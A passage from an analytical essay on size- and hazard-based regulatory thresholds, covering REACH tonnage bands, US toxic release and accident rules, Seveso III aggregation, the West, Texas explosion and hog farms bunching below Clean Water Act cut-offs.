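Those businesses already have to assess the risks under laws on worker safety, consumer products and waste. Without a report from the supplier, each business does its own assessment using general information from a safety data sheet. To find how much the reports would have to save each user to cover their cost, the Commission divided the €5 million by the 3,952 users whose activities no existing report covered, which gives €1,261 each. (A later passage in the review gives the number of users as 9,918, but that would make the figure about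 €500.) The review's lowest estimate for the cost of a user's own assessment is €1,500, so the Commission concluded that the reports would save money.

This conclusion depends on how much of the user's work the report replaces. At €1,500 per assessment, the report would have to replace 84% of the work to cover its cost, which seems optimistic for a business that must still inspect its own premises. At the review's middle estimate of €2,500, it would have to replace only half. The comparison counts only users' savings and leaves out any illness that better protection prevents, so the reports could be worthwhile even if they saved users less than they cost.

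I think there is a stronger case for correcting this than for lowering the threshold generally. The substances are few, their hazards are known, and the missing information is about their use, so suppliers can collect it without testing animals. But in a Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VI* (2025), safety reports still start at 10 tonnes.

### The stalled revision

The EU promised a broad revision of REACH in 2020 and has now dropped it. The Commission produced a first version in September 2025, but its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of proposals, rejected it that month, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue a proposal, because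 firms needed legal certainty. She also cited the industry's high energy costs and competition from Asia, according to The Daily Tribune's *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules*.

The Commission can still change the annexes to REACH without new legislation, and it could use this power to require more data in the low bands, according to the National Law Review article. As of 1 September 2026, it was unclear which changes the Commission would take forward (Lorusso, 2026, *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*). The annexes list the tests, but the 10, 100 and 1,000-tonne thresholds are in the main text of the law, so the tests in each band may change while substances are still sorted by tonnage.

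Cefic, the European chemical industry's main association, called in a February 2025 plan for regulating chemicals according to their analysed risk and not their hazard alone, the trade group pinfa reports. The principle is reasonable, since a toxic substance does little harm if nobody is exposed to it. But analysing risk requires data on both toxicity and exposure, which are often missing for substances in the lowest tonnage band. Applying the principle consistently would mean requiring more data for some low-tonnage substances and less for some high-tonnage ones.

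Environmental and health groups put more weight on enforcement. In a June letter to the Commission, the European Environmental Bureau and the Health and Environment Alliance (EEB and HEAL, 2026) cited ECHA's finding that firms had not updated 54% of active registrations since 2021. Some of those firms may have had nothing to report. But a firm must tell ECHA when its tonnage reaches the next threshold, and if it doesn't, its registration may stay in too low a band.

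### Counting a sorting variable's errors

A regulator can test a sorting variable before putting it into law by listing cases already known to be high or low risk and sorting them by that variable. For each possible threshold, the regulator then counts the high-risk cases below it and the low-risk cases above it.

A list of dangerous substances used to judge whether tonnage is a good sorting variable has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on tonnage. In the Commission's figures, 85 of the 5,744 substances registered only at 1 to 10 tonnes (1.5%) were known CMR substances, compared with 209 of the 3,520 also registered at higher tonnages (5.9%). But REACH requires much less testing of low-tonnage substances, so officials would know of fewer CMR substances among them even if the true shares were equal. If the true share in the lowest band were also 5.9%, the band would contain about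 340 CMR substances, including the 85 already known. The fourfold difference in known shares therefore doesn't establish that low-tonnage substances are less likely to be dangerous. The safest way to find out is to pick substances at random from every band and give them all the same tests.

Suppose a regulator has done this and listed 20 high-risk and 20 low-risk substances. The regulator tries four tonnage thresholds, then a different variable, the tonnage that goes into consumer products. The numbers are invented.

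| Duties begin at | High-risk substances missed, out of 20 | Low-risk substances covered, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne in total | 2 | 16 |
| 10 tonnes in total | 5 | 11 |
| 100 tonnes in total | 11 | 6 |
| 1,000 tonnes in total | 16 | 2 |
| 1 tonne in consumer products | 2 | 7 |

Sorting by total tonnage works slightly better than picking substances at random. The 10-tonne threshold covers 26 substances, of which 15 are high-risk, while a random 26 would include about 13. Sorting by consumer tonnage misses fewer high-risk substances and covers fewer harmless ones than the 10-tonne threshold, so it is more accurate however the regulator weighs the two kinds of error. Compared with the 1,000-tonne threshold, it misses 14 fewer high-risk substances but covers five more harmless ones. To choose between those two, the regulator has to estimate how much harm each kind of error does.

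The regulator must also allow for how common dangerous substances are. Half of this list is high-risk, but perhaps only 40 of every 1,000 substances on the market are. At the error rates in the table, a threshold of 10 tonnes in total would then miss 10 dangerous substances and needlessly cover 528 harmless ones. The consumer threshold would miss 4 and needlessly cover 336. To compare the thresholds, the regulator should multiply these numbers by the cost of each error, then add the cost of measuring the variable. A firm knows how many tonnes it sells, but it may have to ask its customers how many end up in consumer products.

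## Setting lower thresholds for more dangerous substances

Regulators may know how dangerous a chemical is even if they cannot trace where it ends up. Legislators can then set a separate quantity threshold for each substance, with lower thresholds for more dangerous ones. Such *hazard-weighted thresholds* can separate the two chemical plants in the earlier example, which a single tonnage could not. The toxic substance did 10,000 times as much harm per tonne as the irritant. If duties begin at 2 tonnes of the toxic substance and 20,000 tonnes of the irritant, the plant with 50 tonnes of the toxic substance has to comply and the plant with 10,000 tonnes of the irritant does not.

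More generally, suppose legislators want duties to begin at a potential harm of H units, and a tonne of some substance does h units of harm. The threshold for that substance should then be

T = H/h.

In the example, H is 20,000, so T is 20,000 tonnes for the irritant (h = 1) and 2 tonnes for the toxic substance (h = 10,000). Regulators can rarely measure h this precisely. American and European laws on toxic releases, waste and chemical accidents use rougher versions of the formula, usually with a few threshold levels set at round numbers.

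### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public record of the toxic chemicals that American industrial sites release or manage as waste each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it under a 1986 law. The current rules, in eCFR's *Toxic Chemical Release Reporting*, apply to facilities with at least ten full-time employees in listed industries. A facility must report on a chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way, for example as a cleaning solvent.

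Until 1999, those two quantities applied to every chemical on the list, and they produced almost no information about some of the most worrying ones. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), once common in electrical equipment, had been on the list from the start, but the original thresholds led to only six reports on them, according to EPA's *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals* (1999). This rule lowered the thresholds for 18 chemicals and chemical groups that are toxic, last a long time in the environment and build up in living things.

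| Chemical | A facility must report if it handles more than this in a year |
|---|---|
| Most listed chemicals, made or processed | 25,000 pounds |
| Most listed chemicals, used in other ways | 10,000 pounds |
| Persistent chemicals that build up in living things, such as the pesticide aldrin | 100 pounds |
| The most persistent and accumulating of these, such as mercury and PCBs | 10 pounds |
| Dioxins and similar compounds | 0.1 gram |

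A pound of a persistent, accumulating chemical can go on exposing people long after a pound of something else has broken down, and it becomes more concentrated in the animals that absorb it. EPA counted a chemical as persistent if half of it took at least two months to break down in water, soil or sediment, or at least two days in air. It counted a chemical as accumulating if aquatic organisms concentrated it to at least 1,000 times the level in the water around them. International bodies had used stricter tests, such as six months and a factor of 5,000, to choose chemicals to ban or severely restrict. EPA thought those tests too narrow for a programme that only gathers information. This makes economic sense, because reporting costs less than a ban or severe restriction and so is worth requiring at a lower level of hazard.

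The thresholds are only loosely proportional to harm. EPA first considered persistence and accumulation, then the cost to firms, and chose round numbers a factor of ten apart. Dioxins needed a separate threshold because industry produces them in tiny amounts, mostly as by-products. Many commenters wanted a threshold of zero, but EPA preferred a very low number so that firms would know clearly when they had to report. It chose 0.1 gram, which is about 113 million times lower than the general threshold for making a chemical.

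EPA also had to remove exemptions that would have undone the lower thresholds. Firms can normally ignore a chemical that makes up less than 1% of a mixture, or less than 0.1% if it causes cancer. A plant that processed a million pounds of a mixture containing 0.05% mercury would therefore handle 500 pounds of mercury, fifty times the new threshold, without counting any of it. A facility whose releases and other waste of a chemical total no more than 500 pounds a year can also normally use a threshold of a million pounds and file a short certificate instead of a full report. This makes sense for ordinary chemicals, because waste indicates exposure better than the quantity handled does, but 500 pounds is a lot of mercury waste. EPA withdrew both provisions for the 18 chemicals and told firms to stop rounding releases of half a pound or less down to zero.

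Some commenters argued that EPA had no authority to lower thresholds. The 1986 law allows a "different" threshold if it still captures a substantial majority of total releases. A lower threshold always meets that condition, so the commenters inferred that Congress meant to let EPA only raise thresholds. EPA replied that "different" includes both higher and lower thresholds.

A more substantial objection was that EPA had not estimated how much pollution the new reports would reveal at each possible threshold. EPA agreed that it lacked the information to do so. EPA therefore chose 100 and 10 pounds by judgement, and nobody showed that 50 or 200 would have been worse. One commenter wanted proof that releases from such small quantities posed a meaningful risk to health. But much of that evidence would have to come from reports that firms did not yet have to file, as the six reports on PCBs illustrate.

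All 18 thresholds set in 1999 were still in force in August 2026. Lead and many PFAS, a family of very long-lasting industrial chemicals, now also have lowered thresholds of 100 pounds each.

The ten-employee test still applies, and EPA has no general power to change it. A workshop with nine employees that uses 9,000 pounds of mercury a year, 900 times the threshold, normally need not report. The law partly remedies this through *designation*, a regulator's decision to place a particular firm in a stricter tier whatever its size. According to eCFR, EPA can require a particular facility to report because of the toxicity of its chemicals, its closeness to a population centre or its history of releases. A designated facility can have fewer than ten employees, but it must still exceed the threshold for the chemical. EPA also has to know that the workshop exists, which it can't learn from the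 inventory because the workshop doesn't report.

### Hazardous waste

US hazardous waste rules sort businesses into three tiers by how much of the waste they produce each month. According to the EPA, a business is a very small quantity generator at 100 kilograms or less, a small quantity generator between 100 and 1,000 kilograms, and a large quantity generator at 1,000 kilograms or more. But a business also counts as a large quantity generator if it produces more than 1 kilogram a month of acutely hazardous waste, which can kill in small doses.

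At the boundary of the top tier, 1 kilogram of acutely hazardous waste counts as much as 1,000 kilograms of other hazardous waste. At the boundary of the bottom tier, it counts as much as only 100 kilograms, because a business can stay in that tier with up to 1 kilogram of acutely hazardous waste or 100 kilograms of other hazardous waste. A laboratory that produces 0.9 kilograms of acutely hazardous waste has the lightest duties, although a weight of 1,000 would make this equivalent to 900 kilograms of other hazardous waste, close to the top tier. A laboratory that produces 1.1 kilograms has the heaviest duties. Using a weight of 1,000 at both boundaries would lower the bottom tier's limit to 0.1 kilograms and move the first laboratory to the middle tier. The existing rule is simpler, but it is either too lenient just below 1 kilogram or too strict just above it.

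Businesses in the upper two tiers must obtain an identification number from EPA, as the agency's table of requirements shows. Those in the lowest tier must still identify their hazardous waste and send it to an authorised handler, and they may not store more than 1,000 kilograms at any time. A garage that produces 100 kilograms a month would reach that limit in ten months. Without the storage limit, it could stay in the lowest tier for years while building up a dangerous stockpile.

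### The Risk Management Program

The amount stored matters most when the harm comes from an accident, so EPA's Risk Management Program, which Congress ordered in 1990, bases its thresholds on how much of a substance a site holds at one time. A site that exceeds a threshold must assess how an accident could affect its neighbours, run a prevention programme and plan for emergencies. EPA's *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1994) sets thresholds for 77 toxic substances, 63 flammable ones and a class of high explosives, and explains how the agency chose them.

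EPA first had to decide which toxic substances to list. Congress had named 16, including chlorine and ammonia. EPA added others that were deadly in small doses and likely to drift beyond the site. One test of deadliness was whether half a milligram or less per litre of air killed half the animals exposed to it. EPA judged that a liquid would evaporate fast enough to drift if its vapour pressure was at least 10 millimetres of mercury, somewhat more than half that of water. It had first proposed a minimum of 0.5 millimetres, but raised it after deciding that workers could usually contain a spill of a slowly evaporating liquid before much of it reached the neighbours. The change removed 18 chemicals from the list. EPA could still add a slowly evaporating toxic substance with a record of accidents.

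EPA then ranked the toxic substances by a score that combined toxicity and volatility, the tendency to become airborne. It gave substances with similar scores the same threshold, one of seven levels from 500 to 20,000 pounds. J. J. Keller's *List of substances* (2024), a compliance publisher's reprint of the list, gives thresholds of 5,000 pounds for acrolein and 20,000 pounds for acrylonitrile.

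The scores determined the order of the thresholds, but EPA based the lowest and highest on industrial practice. It chose 500 pounds because a drum holds about that much, and 20,000 pounds because firms typically handled such quantities. The highest threshold is therefore only 40 times the lowest, even if the substances differ in danger by more than that. If a substance with the lowest threshold is 1,000 times as dangerous as one with the highest, a site can hold 25 times as much potential harm of the first before its duties begin.

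The threshold for explosives came much closer to T = H/h. EPA chose a level of harm, a potentially lethal blast wave of 3 pounds per square inch at 100 metres, and then calculated the quantity that could produce it, 5,000 pounds. For flammable substances, it set a single threshold of 10,000 pounds, based on the danger of a vapour cloud explosion. A substance that is dangerous in two ways receives the lower of its two thresholds. Methyl chloride's threshold would have been 20,000 pounds based on its toxicity, but it is also flammable, so its threshold is 10,000 pounds.

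Some commenters wanted the thresholds to depend on the site as well, for example on how many people lived nearby or what safety devices the plant had. EPA replied that it could not design a method that would work uniformly across the country, and that a chemical's intrinsic hazard remains wherever a firm uses it. It preferred to consider the site when deciding what a covered firm must do. An owner therefore needs only the list and an inventory of the stock to tell whether a site is covered. But a remote site with 3,000 pounds of a chemical and a site next to a school with the same amount are either both covered or both exempt.

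### Seveso III and the addition rule

The European Union's law on major chemical accidents, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), is known as Seveso III, after the Italian town where an accident released dioxin in 1976. For most substances, it sets one threshold for basic duties and a higher one for stricter duties. For chlorine, these are 10 and 25 tonnes, according to the version of the list published by Ireland's Health and Safety Authority.

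Separate thresholds leave a gap, because a site can hold several dangerous substances and stay just below the threshold for each. Seveso III closes it with an *aggregation rule*, a rule that adds quantities together so that splitting them does not escape a threshold. The operator divides the quantity of each substance (q) by that substance's own threshold (Q) and adds the results. Duties begin when

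q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1.

Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine, which has a threshold of 10 tonnes, and 25 tonnes of ammonia, which has a threshold of 50. Dividing each quantity by its threshold gives 0.6 for chlorine and 0.5 for ammonia. The sum is 1.1, which exceeds 1, so the site has to comply even though it is below both thresholds. Adding the tonnages would give 31, which is not a clear measure of the danger because a tonne of chlorine is more dangerous than a tonne of ammonia.

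The rule is exact if every threshold follows T = H/h. Each fraction q/T then equals qh/H, the substance's potential harm as a share of H, so the fractions add up to 1 exactly when the total potential harm reaches H. If the thresholds are approximate, the sum is approximate too. For example, if a better estimate put chlorine's threshold at 15 tonnes, the same site would score 0.9 and have no duties.

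The sum also assumes that the harms are of the same kind and that the substances do not make each other more dangerous. Operators therefore do separate sums for poisoning, for fire and explosion, and for damage to the environment, but the formula adds nothing for two chemicals that react violently with each other. Operators may leave out a substance that is present at 2% of its threshold or less (200 kilograms for chlorine) if it is stored where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

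The Toxics Release Inventory has a narrower aggregation rule, which adds up the amounts of chemicals in the same family. A factory that handles 6 pounds each of two mercury compounds counts as handling 12 pounds and must report.

Seveso III also sets thresholds for categories of hazard. For example, a substance that gives off flammable gas on contact with water has thresholds of 100 and 500 tonnes, even if it isn't listed by name. If a substance is also listed by name, the quantities listed for it apply instead, according to *Annex I Dangerous Substances* (2020). The American accident list has no such categories for toxic and flammable substances, so a new toxic or flammable substance has no threshold until EPA adds it to the list.

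### The explosion at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, heated a store of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. About thirty tons of it exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 260, according to *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016) by the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Twelve of the dead were emergency responders.

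The Risk Management Program covered the depot only because of its ammonia. CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) found that the company had carried out the required hazard review for its ammonia, which considered toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes, but not fire or explosion. The company did not have to review its ammonium nitrate, because that substance was not on the programme's list. The company held between 80,000 and 120,000 pounds of it, and could have held ten times as much without the programme covering it.

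In the early 1990s, EPA considered listing ammonium nitrate and other reactive substances but deferred the decision because it had no adequate technical basis for estimating how they could harm people off site. It did list high explosives, then removed them in 1998 to settle a lawsuit by explosives makers. However, that class had never included fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate.

The 5,000-pound threshold for high explosives suggests how large the omission was, since the depot at West held 16 to 24 times that amount of ammonium nitrate. Ammonium nitrate is a weaker explosive, but even if each pound had counted as only a quarter of a pound of high explosive, the depot would have held at least four times the threshold. The method behind that threshold, however, suits only substances that detonate, and EPA thought many unstable chemicals were unlikely to do so.

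The Agricultural Retailers Association opposed listing ammonium nitrate even after the explosion. According to Feedstuffs' *West Fertilizer explosion scrutinized*, it argued that the programme exists to prevent releases into the air and that ammonium nitrate is a dry solid. Air releases are the concern for most of the listed substances, but EPA had based the explosives threshold on blast waves. CSB relied on that precedent and concluded that ammonium nitrate also met the three legal criteria for listing, which are the severity of the harm, the likelihood of an accident and the number of people exposed.

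Listing a substance helps only if its threshold is low enough. Seveso III lists ammonium nitrate with four pairs of thresholds, depending on its composition. For ordinary fertiliser grade, the lower threshold is 1,250 tonnes, and the West depot had 36 to 54 tonnes. The European rule would not have covered the depot for its ammonium nitrate either, unless the material had been off-specification or had failed a detonation test, in which case the threshold is 10 tonnes.

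Listing might not have prevented the explosion, since the company's ammonia review shows how little a compulsory review can achieve. But it would have obliged the company to examine the substance that exploded. American law already imposed a general duty to handle any extremely hazardous substance safely, whatever the quantity and whether or not it was listed. CSB believes that EPA could probably have cited the depot under this duty, but EPA did not. A general duty relies on owners to recognise the hazard, so a list is most useful to those who would not.

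### Hazards, quantities and lists

Regulators can set thresholds by hazard only if they know the hazard. If a rule uses a list of named substances, an unstudied substance has no threshold and is treated as harmless. Seveso III's hazard categories cover substances that aren't named, but only after someone has tested and classified them. Under REACH the problem is circular, because how much testing a substance gets depends on its tonnage band. Accident records can also mislead. EPA first proposed to list sulphuric acid because of its history of accidents, then found that some of those accidents had involved oleum, a more dangerous fuming mixture, and listed oleum instead.

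Firms must also be able to measure the quantity, which becomes harder as thresholds fall. A factory knows how many tonnes of solvent it buys, but it has to estimate how much dioxin its processes create. EPA planned to publish standard mercury emission factors, so that a power station without its own measurements could calculate its releases from the coal it burned. If a firm knows that a purchased mixture contains a toxic chemical but has no information on the concentration, the inventory's rules allow it to leave the chemical out of the calculation. To limit such gaps, federal regulations require many suppliers to tell industrial customers the percentage of each toxic chemical in a mixture.

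Finally, someone has to keep the list up to date. Congress required EPA to review the accident list at least every five years, and anyone may petition for a change, though the petitioner has to prove the case. This process can be slow, as it has been for ammonium nitrate. CSB recommended in 2002 that EPA cover reactive hazards, and in 2016 that it list ammonium nitrate specifically. EPA left it out of the amendments adopted in January 2017 and planned no immediate action, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary* on the recommendation. In February 2023, almost ten years after the explosion, EPA told the board it intended to evaluate the listing in a future action, according to a later *Status Change Summary* from CSB (2023).

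## Drawing the line when firms can change size to avoid it

Even if legislators adjust a size threshold to account for danger, firms near it still have a reason to stay below it. This often leads to *bunching*, an unusual concentration of firms just below the threshold. American hog farms are a useful case because economists have measured both the bunching and what happened to the water downstream.

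### The 2003 rules for livestock farms

Large hog farms keep their animals indoors, store the manure as a liquid in pits or ponds, and later spread it on fields. The ponds can overflow. If farmers spread more manure than their crops can absorb, rain washes nitrogen and phosphorus into streams, where these nutrients feed algae. The water then loses oxygen, which can kill fish.

The Clean Water Act has covered large livestock farms since the 1970s, but at first a farm needed a permit only if it already had a documented discharge into public waters, and the Act did not limit how much manure farmers spread on their fields. In 2003 EPA required farms above a certain size (2,500 animals for hogs of at least 55 pounds) to apply for a permit and follow a plan that matched the manure they spread to their soil and crops. Industry and environmental groups both sued. In 2008 EPA dropped the requirement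 that every large farm apply for a permit, but strengthened the rules on manure.

### Why a jump in duties creates a gap

*Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*, an early draft by two economists at the US Department of Agriculture (Sneeringer and Key 2010), explains how such a rule affects a farmer's choice of herd size. Suppose a farm earns $10 a year per hog, and following the rules costs $2 per hog, with no fixed cost. Once the farm reaches the threshold of 2,500 hogs, the rules cover the manure from every hog. A farm with 2,499 hogs earns $24,990, and one more hog would cut this to $20,000. The owner would have to expand to 3,124 hogs to earn as much as before, so nobody with these costs would choose a herd of between 2,500 and 3,123.

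More generally, let π(L) be the profit from L hogs before regulation, r(L) the expected cost of regulation and m the largest exempt herd. The unprofitable range extends from m up to the size L at which

π(L) − r(L) = π(m).

A farm owner who would otherwise have chosen a size just above the threshold can legally stay below it or expand well past it. The rule costs a farm either the price of complying or the expected fine, whichever is lower. The expected fine is the probability of detection times the size of the fine. If a state never inspects its farms, the rule costs them nothing and farmers have no reason to bunch below the threshold. A smooth distribution of farm sizes can therefore mean either that the rule is cheap to follow or that nobody enforces it.

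### How economists measure bunching

To find how many farms are just below 2,500 hogs because of the rule, economists need to compare the number there with an estimate of how many there would have been without it. In their draft, Sneeringer and Key divide farms into size classes 100 hogs wide, fit a smooth curve to the number of farms in each class, and compare the actual number just below the threshold with the number on the curve. They leave out round numbers such as 1,000 and 1,500 when fitting the curve because farms cluster there anyway.

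A common modern hog barn holds 1,200 animals, so a farm with two barns has 2,400, just below the threshold. Some farms would be that size regardless of the law. To allow for this, the draft measures the excess of farms at 1,200 and at 3,600, where no federal threshold applies, and subtracts the average of the two from the excess at 2,400.

In an example with invented numbers, the curve predicts that 1.5% of farms have between 2,400 and 2,499 hogs, but 5.5% do, an excess of 4 percentage points. The average excess at 1,200 and 3,600 is 1 point, which leaves 3 points that the barns do not explain. If another 35% of farms are above the threshold, the share of potentially regulated farms that avoided the rule is 3/(3 + 35), or about 8%.

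The correction for barn size could remove too much of the excess of farms just below the threshold. The industry may have settled on 1,200-hog barns partly because two of them fit under the threshold, which had been at 2,500 hogs before 2003. In that case, some of the excess that the economists attribute to barns is avoidance. Bunching in reported sizes can also come from farms misreporting their size without changing it.

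*Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) uses a regression-discontinuity design, which looks for an abrupt change at a cut-off. Sneeringer and Key describe the data and main results in a summary for the Department of Agriculture, *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff* (2012). They compared the national farm censuses of 2002 and 2007, using only farms that fatten pigs for market, because those farms all had the same threshold. In 2002 the number of farms changed smoothly across the 2,500-hog threshold, but by 2007 there was a sharp break. An estimated 8% of potentially regulated farms near the threshold had avoided the rules by staying just below it, and up to 23% had in some states.

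Sneeringer and Key found that most of the avoidance came from new farms that opened just below the threshold, not from existing farms that shrank. This makes sense because an owner can easily plan two barns instead of three but would lose a lot by leaving a finished barn empty. A regulator who checks only whether existing firms have shrunk will therefore miss most of the avoidance.

### What happened to the water

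The effect on pollution was larger than one might expect from the 8%. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) linked records of livestock farms in Iowa, the largest hog-producing state, to water monitors downstream. The data covered 2000 to 2012, according to Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025).

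Ammonia fell by 6–8% downstream of large hog farms after the 2003 rules. The drop was largest in months of heavy rain, as expected if farms were spilling less manure and losing less of it from their fields. Phosphorus and dissolved oxygen showed little or no sign of improvement. Pollution increased downstream of mid-sized farms, which were exempt. The number of these farms had grown so much that the estimated effect of the rules on Iowa's water as a whole was not statistically different from zero.

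Despite this result, the rules may have had some effect, since variation between monitors could hide a small improvement. Some of the additional mid-sized farms would probably have opened without the rules, as Iowa's hog herd had been growing since the 1980s. But Chen, the study's lead author, told the university that the rules encouraged many operations to enter the industry below the cut-off. EPA had justified the cost of the rules by the improvement it expected in water quality. Sneeringer and Key point out that EPA's estimates left out possible changes in the distribution of farm sizes.

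Other evidence supports the finding that exempt farms pollute. *Chronic and Acute Water contamination from Animal Feeding Operations* (Palandri, 2025) found that in Iowa between 2004 and 2017, each additional livestock operation in a river's drainage area raised phosphorus downstream by 6.0% and reactive nitrogen by 1.6%. The effects grew with herd size but were also detectable for farms below the federal threshold.

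Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold. North Carolina requires a permit from farms with liquid manure once they exceed 250 hogs, compared with 2,500 under the federal rule. This makes avoidance more expensive, because staying under the lower limit means giving up far more of the savings from large-scale production. It also regulates many more farms, and the fixed costs of compliance weigh more heavily on these smaller ones. France, by contrast, raised its threshold for stricter oversight of pig farms from 2,000 animals to 3,000 in 2024.

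### Farms with similar manure and different duties

The American rules set a separate threshold for each type of animal, much as accident laws do for each chemical. The rules originally applied to farms with 1,000 "animal units", where one unit is roughly 2.5 market hogs, 0.7 dairy cows or 100 chickens. The current thresholds include 700 mature dairy cows, 2,500 hogs and, for farms that handle manure dry, 82,000 laying hens or 125,000 chickens raised for meat.

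These weights do not match the amount of manure very well. Sneeringer and Key (2013), in *Effects of CAFO Regulations on Livestock Producers' Behaviors*, compare two farms under the federal rules, which cover livestock farms legally classed as concentrated animal feeding operations (CAFOs). A farm with 25,000 laying hens produces an estimated 486 tons of manure and is exempt, while one with 125,000 meat chickens produces 435 tons and is regulated. If manure rises in proportion to the number of hens, an egg farm could produce almost 1,600 tons before reaching its threshold, over three and a half times as much as the regulated chicken farm.

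Such mismatches are a flaw in the law, but they let economists compare farms that have similar amounts of manure but different duties. Using the 2007 farm census, Sneeringer and Key found that regulated farms spread manure on 3 to 9 percentage points more of their land than exempt farms with similar amounts of manure. Regulated farms also grew crops that absorbed more nitrogen per acre. Both practices reduce runoff. When the economists matched regulated and exempt farms more closely, however, only the difference in crops remained.

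The regulated farms were more often hog and poultry farms, and the exempt ones more often dairy farms, so some of the remaining difference may come from the type of farming. The study was preliminary and measured farming practices, not water quality. It suggests the rules changed how some large farms used their manure, which is consistent with the modest fall in ammonia in Iowa.

### French firms with 49 employees

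Many French labour laws, including a duty to share profits with staff, begin to apply at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these laws from the bunching of firms just below that number. It finds that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy is 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost.

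These losses arise partly because productive firms stay too small. Hog farmers who stop at 2,499 animals lose efficiency in the same way, but their smaller herds also produce less manure, which in Kaplow's model is a benefit of the incentive to shrink. The benefit disappears if another exempt farm opens nearby to supply the missing hogs. Regulators cannot learn from a study of bunching alone whether this has happened, so they also need a measurement of the harm, as in Iowa.

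### Aggregation rules

A farmer who wants 4,800 hogs could set up two companies with 2,400 each on neighbouring plots to stay under a size threshold. Aggregation rules can prevent this by counting sites or companies together, as they do with chemicals. Under the federal livestock rules, two farms with the same owner count as one if they adjoin each other or share a waste disposal system.

It is hard to decide which farms to count together. If the rule combines only farms with the same legal owner, a farmer can avoid it by putting one farm in a relative's name. Many hog farmers also raise animals under contract for a larger company. If ten of them each keep 2,400 hogs for the same company, the farms stay exempt because they have different owners, although the company has 24,000 hogs in total. A broader rule could count every farm that a company supplies or controls, but inspectors would then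 have to examine contracts and shareholdings as well as barns.

A rule that combines all sites under common ownership can also be too broad. If a company owns two farms 300 kilometres apart, their manure goes into different rivers, so the size of the combined herd is a poor measure of the pollution in either. For local pollution, it makes more sense to combine sites that drain into the same stream. Common ownership matters more when small firms are exempt because they cannot afford to comply, since a small site owned by a large company can use its parent's lawyers and engineers. Ownership can also be relevant to the harm itself, as it was for workplace deaths at the small sites of mid-sized firms. Legislators likewise have to decide when to count an AI developer and its affiliates together.

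If the new farms just below the threshold were independent businesses, no aggregation rule would have prevented most of the avoidance that Sneeringer and Key found, because farmers who each choose to build a smaller farm have not split up a larger one.

### Gradual duties

Legislators can make the jump smaller by spreading duties over several thresholds. Suppose a hog farm earns $10 per animal and the rules cost a flat $5,000 a year. With a single threshold, owners avoid herds that exceed it by less than about 500 hogs. If legislators instead split the rules into five duties of $1,000 each and introduce them at intervals of 500 hogs, owners avoid herds that exceed any of the five thresholds by less than about 100 hogs.

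With gradual duties, the total range of sizes that owners avoid is still 500 hogs. If farms would otherwise be spread evenly across sizes, about as many owners will choose a smaller herd as before. But each gives up at most 100 hogs instead of 500, so the total reduction in output is a fifth as large.

A fee can remove the jump if it applies only to hogs above the threshold, as income tax brackets do with income. If a farm pays $2 for each hog above 2,500, its owner still gains $8 from each one. Other duties are harder to divide this way. A farm either needs a permit or it doesn't, and an inspector looking at a field can't tell which hogs the manure came from.

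Iowa's rules show how much the size of each regulatory step matters. The state requires farms with more than 500 animal units, about 1,250 hogs, to write a manure management plan and update it every year, according to *Environmental Regulation of Hog Feeding Operations* (Chen and Lade, 2018). In nearly every county, proposed indoor farms must also score at least half the available points on a test that covers their distance from water, their manure storage and other features. They must earn at least a quarter of the points available for each of water, air and community impact.

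Yet Chen and Lade's chart of Iowa hog farms has a sharp spike just below 2,500 animals. The lower steps are evidently small compared with the step at 2,500, where the federal rules begin. A flow chart in *Size-Based Regulations, Productivity, and Environmental Quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2018) shows that Iowa also requires a construction permit starting at 1,000 animal units, which is equivalent to 2,500 hogs. Some of the bunching in Iowa may therefore be a response to state law. A regulator who adds a new duty at an existing threshold for simplicity makes the step there larger.

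More steps also mean more work for everyone. Each threshold needs its own definitions, forms and checks, and a growing firm has to learn new rules several times instead of once. Starting the steps below the old threshold gives small firms new duties, while starting them at the old threshold lightens the duties of firms just above it.

### Multi-year averages

If a law measures size on a single date, a firm can shrink for that date and grow again afterwards. Averaging over several years makes this more expensive. If a threshold of 2,500 hogs applies to a farm's three-year average, a farm with 2,600 hogs in each of the first two years would have to keep fewer than 2,300 in the third to stay below it. An average also protects a firm that crosses the threshold in one unusually good year.

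The drawback of averaging is that it delays regulation of growing firms. A farm that expands from 1,500 hogs to 4,000 has a three-year average of 2,333 in its first year at the new size, so it is exempt for that year despite being far above the threshold. New firms have no past sizes to average, so legislators have to decide whether to use their first year's size or a forecast.

A rule that requires a firm to stay above the threshold for several years in a row delays its duties even longer and is easier to avoid. Under France's 2019 PACTE law, many duties begin only after a firm has been at or above the threshold for five consecutive calendar years, and one year below it restarts the count. With a threshold of 50 employees, a firm could avoid these duties by employing 60 people for four years, dropping to 49 for one, and repeating the cycle.

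The right period for measuring size depends on how the harm occurs. An average suits pollution that builds up slowly, but one overfull manure pond can poison a stream in a day, so the largest herd of the year is more relevant for spills. The American livestock rules are closer to this second approach because they count animals that a farm confines for at least 45 days in a year. Either method has little effect on a farm that permanently keeps 2,400 hogs because it built two barns. Averaging is most useful for measures that firms can easily change from year to year, such as revenue.

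### Status that lasts: "once in, always in"

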